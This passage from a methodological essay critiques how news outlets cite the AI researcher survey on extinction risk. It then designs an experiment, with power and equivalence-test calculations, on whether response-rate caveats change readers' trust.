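| Gizmodo | "Researchers" | None | "December" (it was October 2023) | Extinction only |
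| Portfolio | "Half of AI researchers" in the teaser, with a note on the sample in the text | 10%, with the counts | December 2024 | Full description |
| SMARTmania | "1,489 people", without saying who they were | About a tenth | December 2024 | Extinction or "permanent serious weakening" |
| *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* | Researchers who answered the question | None in the main text | 2023 | Word for word |
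| Playtech | "Researchers" and "respondents" | None, and no number invited | 1–9 October 2026 | Paraphrase |

Gizmodo's article is the worst. Besides the problems in the table, it presents a median as a single shared forecast, and it says that AI would "become uncontrollable", a cause that the general question doesn't mention. It also understates one result by reporting that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance of extinction, when 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

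Portfolio comes closest to a full caveat. Its note on the method comes immediately before the extinction figures, and it explains that the outcome is broader than extinction. But the teaser, which reaches people who never open the article, says without a caveat that half of AI researchers estimate the risk at 10% or more.

SMARTmania fits a decent caveat into just three sentences, which give the date, the scope of the question, the mean and median, the number of answers and the response rate. It omits that the respondents were AI researchers, and "weakening" is much milder than "disempowerment".

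*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* omits the response rate of the researcher survey it cites, but the survey's date matters more. The paper mainly uses the survey to show that researchers disagree far more than AI models do. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers run from 0% to 70%, and moderate self-selection would not change that conclusion. The date matters because the paper, dated November 2026, compares the models' median of 10% with the researchers' median of 5% from 2023. The researchers' median in the 2024 round, published two months before the paper, was also 10%, so the newer data removes the gap.

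Playtech's coverage of the Cybernews survey gives the dates and the participants' main regions (43.7% of the 103 came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America), but it omits how many people Cybernews invited. Its caveat that the survey "does not represent a consensus" of the scientific community is true but doesn't address this omission, since even a survey answered by every AI researcher could fail to find a consensus. The right wording is "103 researchers who answered an online survey with an unknown response rate".

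Sandle's claim that more than half of "those questioned" favour slowing or stopping frontier development fits the Cybernews results, in which 39.2% wanted to slow it and 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension. If that was the source, "stopping" overstates the second option. "More than half" is also uncertain, because even a random sample of this size would be too small to reliably distinguish the 54.9% total from half.

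### Five errors and their corrections

| Error | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a margin of error as if it covered self-selection | "51% of AI researchers, plus or minus 2.5 points" | "51% of respondents; the 2.5-point margin doesn't allow for worried researchers being more likely to answer" |
| Stating "unrepresentative" as proven | "The survey is unrepresentative of AI researchers" | "About 10% responded, and nobody knows whether the rest hold similar views" |
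| Giving a rate without context | "Only 10% responded" | "About 10% responded, which is normal for such a large email survey but leaves room for self-selection" |
| Putting the caveat far from its figure | "Half of AI researchers" on page 1, the rate on page 20 | "Half of the AI researchers who answered (10% of those invited)" on page 1 |
| Applying caveats only to unwelcome results | "A survey with a 10% response rate found alarm, but only 3% of AI researchers are mainly worried about existential risk" | "A survey with a 10% response rate found alarm; in another, with a 4% rate, 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern" |

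The margin of error is even less meaningful for the ESPAI than for an ordinary poll. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find at the six venues instead of drawing a random sample. The margin is therefore meaningful only if chance determined who answered, which critics dispute.

The word "unrepresentative" is sometimes correct. It fits Palisade Research's interviewees, and it fits the 2023 ESPAI with respect to women and people from industry. But nobody has shown that the ESPAI's respondents hold different opinions from the people who didn't answer. A writer who uses the word should say in what respect the sample is unrepresentative.

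Context for a response rate can reassure readers too much. If a writer says only that 10% is normal for a survey sent to about 20,000 people, readers may conclude that nonresponse is nothing to worry about.

Corrections can also appear too far from the claims they correct. AAPOR asks researchers to correct public errors in a forum as similar as possible to the original. The correction to Tegmark's Time article appeared on an online forum instead of in the magazine.

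It is easy to apply caveats unevenly without noticing. Portfolio gives the ESPAI's response rate, then cites the UCL survey's reassuring 3% without that survey's even lower rate. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also generalises from a sample, in this case 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. Anyone who objects to "half of AI researchers" in a warning about extinction should object to "most AI researchers" there. Writers can guard against this by drafting one caveat with blanks for the number of answers, the response rate and the population, and filling it in for every survey they cite.

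## Testing a caveat on readers

Arguments for any particular wording still rely on experiments about unemployment figures, COVID-19 and opinion polls. Researchers could test whether a caveat weakens or strengthens a message about expert alarm by randomly assigning people to read versions of one article about AI that differ only in how they cite the 2024 ESPAI.

### Five messages and a critic

All participants read a news article of about 200 words. One passage varies, and each group reads its own sentence plus those of the groups above it:

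| Group | Sentence added |
|---|---|
| 1. No figure | "Some AI researchers worry that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power." |
| 2. Figure | "In a December 2024 survey, 51% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of this at 10% or more." |
| 3. Response rate | "About nine in ten of those invited didn't answer." |
| 4. Warning | "Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true share is lower." |
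| 5. Checks | "In the previous year's survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same typical answer as everyone else, though this doesn't rule out a milder bias." |

Comparing neighbouring groups isolates the effect of one sentence. The first comparison is important because a caveat has nothing to weaken if the 51% doesn't change anyone's mind. The design can't show the effect of the words "who answered", since every version with a figure contains them. Testing those words would require a sixth group that reads "51% of AI researchers".

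AI Impacts tested its survey questions by having people talk through what they thought each one meant. Using the same method on these sentences before the experiment starts would catch misreadings, such as taking the 10% chance to mean 10% of researchers.

A week later, half of each group reads a critic's attack on the sample, and the other half reads an unrelated article of the same length. Everyone then answers the questions again. The critic's text should be accurate and identical for all groups. The critic can't accuse the writer of hiding the response rate, which would be false for groups 3 to 5, but can say that articles about the survey often leave the rate out. The critic also has to state the 51% figure before attacking it, because group 1 hasn't seen it.

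Dries, McDowell and colleagues used a similar sequence with 800 people in *When evidence changes*. Participants read a fictitious health authority statement, with or without a note of uncertainty, that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. The finding later changed. According to the paper's subtitle, communicating uncertainty "protects against a loss of trust". A critic of the ESPAI has weaker evidence than a changed finding, because a low response rate shows only that the 51% might be wrong.

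### What to measure

The experiment has five outcomes:

- *Estimated share.* "Out of every 100 researchers who publish at leading AI venues, how many would put the chance at 10% or more?" Participants also give the lowest and highest numbers they would find believable.
- *Trust in the number.* Participants rate how reliable and trustworthy the 51% is on 7-point scales, as in the 2020 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Group 1 skips this question in the first session.
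- *Trust in the source.* Separate questions cover the researchers who answered, the survey's organisers and the article's writer. Group 1 rates only the writer at first.
- *Own concern.* Participants say how worried they are about AI.
- *Support for a policy.* Participants say how far they agree that companies should stop training more capable models until outside inspectors confirm that the companies can control them.

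The policy needs a real downside, so that people disagree about it. In the Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for agreement to rise, and it was 96% afterwards.

These outcomes can move in different directions. Disclosing a caveat may raise trust in the writer but lower trust in the 51% figure. A reader may decide that only a third of researchers are concerned and still find that alarming. Someone who worries mainly about jobs may support the policy whatever researchers think about extinction. Compared with the fourth message, the fifth could raise readers' estimates of the share of researchers who are concerned, but lower trust in the writer if the reassurance sounds like an excuse.

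An effect also tends to shrink as it passes from one belief to the next. Suppose a caveat lowers readers' estimate of the share by 0.25 standard deviations, 30% of that change carries over to concern, and 30% of the change in concern carries over to policy support. Policy support then falls by about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take roughly 31,000 people per group, so a smaller experiment will probably find no significant effect on policy support even if the caveat changed what people believe about researchers.

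### How many participants a difference requires

For a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. Schneider and colleagues found that a "low quality" label reduced trust by 0.25. For a difference of that size, n is about 250.

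Researchers who recruit 300 people per group may find that disclosing the response rate lowers trust by 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to +0.06. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a loss of 0.25. The experiment was therefore too small to tell whether the caveat reduces trust, and it would be wrong to report that the caveat had no effect.

Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Schneider and colleagues (2022) are more careful and write in their abstract that responses to a high-quality label were "not significantly different" from responses to no label, but even this wording is easy to misread as "no effect".

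### Showing that a caveat costs little

No experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can rule out effects above a chosen size. The researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, here 0.1 standard deviations. They then test two hypotheses, that the caveat lowers trust by at least 0.1 and that it raises trust by at least 0.1. If they can reject both, the effect is too small to matter by that definition. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

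The number needed in each group, if the true difference is zero, is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.1²

or 1,713, as Lakens' table confirms. Testing only whether the caveat costs less than 0.1, and ignoring possible gains, would take about 1,240. That shortcut suits an advocate, but not someone who wants readers to have the right amount of confidence, for whom an unjustified gain is also an error.

Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary one gives four possible results, which the table illustrates with invented numbers:

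| People per group | Change in trust | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.06 | −0.23 to 0.03 | Undetermined |
| 1,713 | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.05 | No detectable change, and any cost is below 0.1 |
| 1,713 | −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.21 to −0.09 | A real cost, probably above 0.1 |
| 4,000 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 | −0.09 to −0.01 | A real cost, but below 0.1 |

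It is optimistic to assume that a caveat makes no difference. If stating the response rate causes a true drop of 0.05, an experiment with 1,713 people per group has only about a 43% chance of showing that the drop is below 0.1. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,950 people per group. Lakens warns that usually only a meta-analysis has enough data for limits as narrow as ±0.1.

A wider limit would require fewer respondents, but it has to correspond to a difference that matters. On a 7-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of about 1.3, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.13 points, close to the average drop in trust that Kerr and colleagues found when a range was added. A limit of 0.3 would allow researchers to call a caveat harmless even if it lowered trust more than the "low quality" label did. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner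 (2026) recommend stating the limits prominently and justifying them, and they provide a free online calculator for the tests.

Researchers should also fix the equivalence limits before they see the data, because the choice of limits can change the result. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, one reanalysed study met the criteria for equivalence at ±0.15 but not at ±0.10. Another just missed at the declared limit of ±0.20 (p = 0.051), and the paper rightly calls that result inconclusive. The second study would have met the criteria at ±0.25.

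Research on repetition offers a usable model for the whole procedure. *That's just like, your opinion, man* tests whether people find opinions truer when they have seen them before. The researchers set a smallest effect of interest, then ran both an ordinary test and an equivalence test to check whether an effect exists and whether it is large enough to matter. Their participants rated both repeated and new statements, which allows a smaller sample. But a caveat experiment needs separate groups, because people who have read the response rate can't judge the figure as if they hadn't.

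*A practical test of the link between perceived identifiability and prosociality* is a better guide for reporting. Its researchers registered their equivalence tests in advance and translated the limit of 0.2 standard deviations into ordinary units, such as 5.22 questions out of 106. They reported both tests, although only one passed. A caveat experiment could likewise express its limit as points on the trust scale or as a number of researchers out of 100.

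### What the critic adds to the numbers

With 1,713 people in each of five groups, the first session needs 8,565 participants, somewhat fewer than Kerr and colleagues surveyed in their international study. Half of each group then reads the critic's attack, leaving about 857 people in each of ten cells. Among those who read the attack, the experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 between two messages.

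Testing whether a caveat protects trust is harder. The protective effect is the drop in trust that criticism causes without the caveat, minus the drop it causes with the caveat, so the estimate combines random error from four averages. With 857 people per cell, the smallest protective effect the experiment can reliably detect is about 0.19. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 3,140 people per cell, or 31,400 across all ten cells.

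Using the first session's answers to adjust the second session's results would make smaller differences detectable. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, the detectable differences fall from 0.14 to 0.10 and from 0.19 to 0.14. But people who have already rated a number may stick to their rating to seem consistent, which would make the critic look less effective.

Some participants won't come back after a week. If a fifth drop out, the researchers need to start with about 10,700 to keep 8,565. They should also compare the dropout rates of the five groups and the first answers of those who left, because nonresponse could bias this experiment too.

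Counting trust in the source as one outcome, the first session alone allows 46 comparisons between pairs of groups. About two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no message had any effect, so the researchers should name their main comparison in advance. For the central question, a sensible choice is to compare the estimated share in group 4 with that in group 2.

### Prior views and attention

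Before reading the article, participants should report how worried they are about AI, how much they know about it and what share of researchers they think are concerned, because the article may change their answers. Asking immediately beforehand could put people on guard, so these questions belong in a separate survey a few days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

An average can hide differences between groups, as it did in the Harvard study. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. If Dries and colleagues' pattern holds, a caveat's effects on worried and dismissive readers could even cancel out. If half the participants are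 worried, the first session can detect a difference of about 0.19 between the caveat's effects on the two groups.

After the main questions in the second session, participants should say from memory what share of the invited researchers answered the survey. Those in groups 1 and 2 who didn't read the critic never saw the response rate, so their guesses show what people assume when a writer leaves it out.

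This check matters most when the result looks reassuring, because a caveat that nobody reads will easily pass an equivalence test. If only 60% of participants notice the response rate and it lowers their trust by 0.15, the average loss across the whole group is 0.09, which is below the limit. Dropping the inattentive participants from the caveat groups wouldn't solve this, because the rest would be more attentive than group 2 and might have trusted the figure less anyway. The main analysis should include everyone in their assigned group, and the researchers should report alongside it how many people noticed the response rate.

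### Reading the results against both standards

An advocate would naturally measure how much of the figure's effect remains when the caveat is added. If group 1 estimates that 30% of researchers are concerned, group 2 estimates 45% and group 4 estimates 40%, then the 51% figure raised the estimate by 15 points and the caveat reduced that increase by a third.

Judging whether readers have the right amount of confidence requires a benchmark, and the estimated share is the only outcome that has one. If s is the survey's result and t is a reader's estimate, the selection ratio that would reconcile them is

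k = s × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − s))

An estimate of 46% implies a ratio of 1.2, which is easy to defend, while an estimate of 20% implies 4.2, well above the ratio of three that Christiano considered implausibly large. A single reader's ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because the estimate also reflects their prior beliefs. But if most of group 4 answered 20% and most of group 2 answered 45%, the caveat would have lowered belief too far.

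The range of values that participants find believable is as important as their best estimate. Participants who see the response rate should be less certain than those who see only the figure, so their ranges should be wider even if their best estimates are the same.

| Possible effect of the caveat | For persuasion | For accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate falls from 51% to 46%, and the range widens | Small loss | Success |
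| Estimate falls from 51% to 20% | Large loss | Failure, because readers discard too much |
| Estimate stays at 51%, the range doesn't widen, and trust in the writer rises | Success | Failure, because readers are no less certain |
| Estimate falls, but less than group 2's does after the critic | Loss at first, possible gain later | Depends on where the estimates end up |

Campaigners would most like to see the result in the third row, where the caveat changes nothing, and an equivalence test on the estimated share would support calling the caveat harmless. But by the second standard such a caveat has failed, unless readers who saw the figure without it were already allowing for the people who didn't answer.
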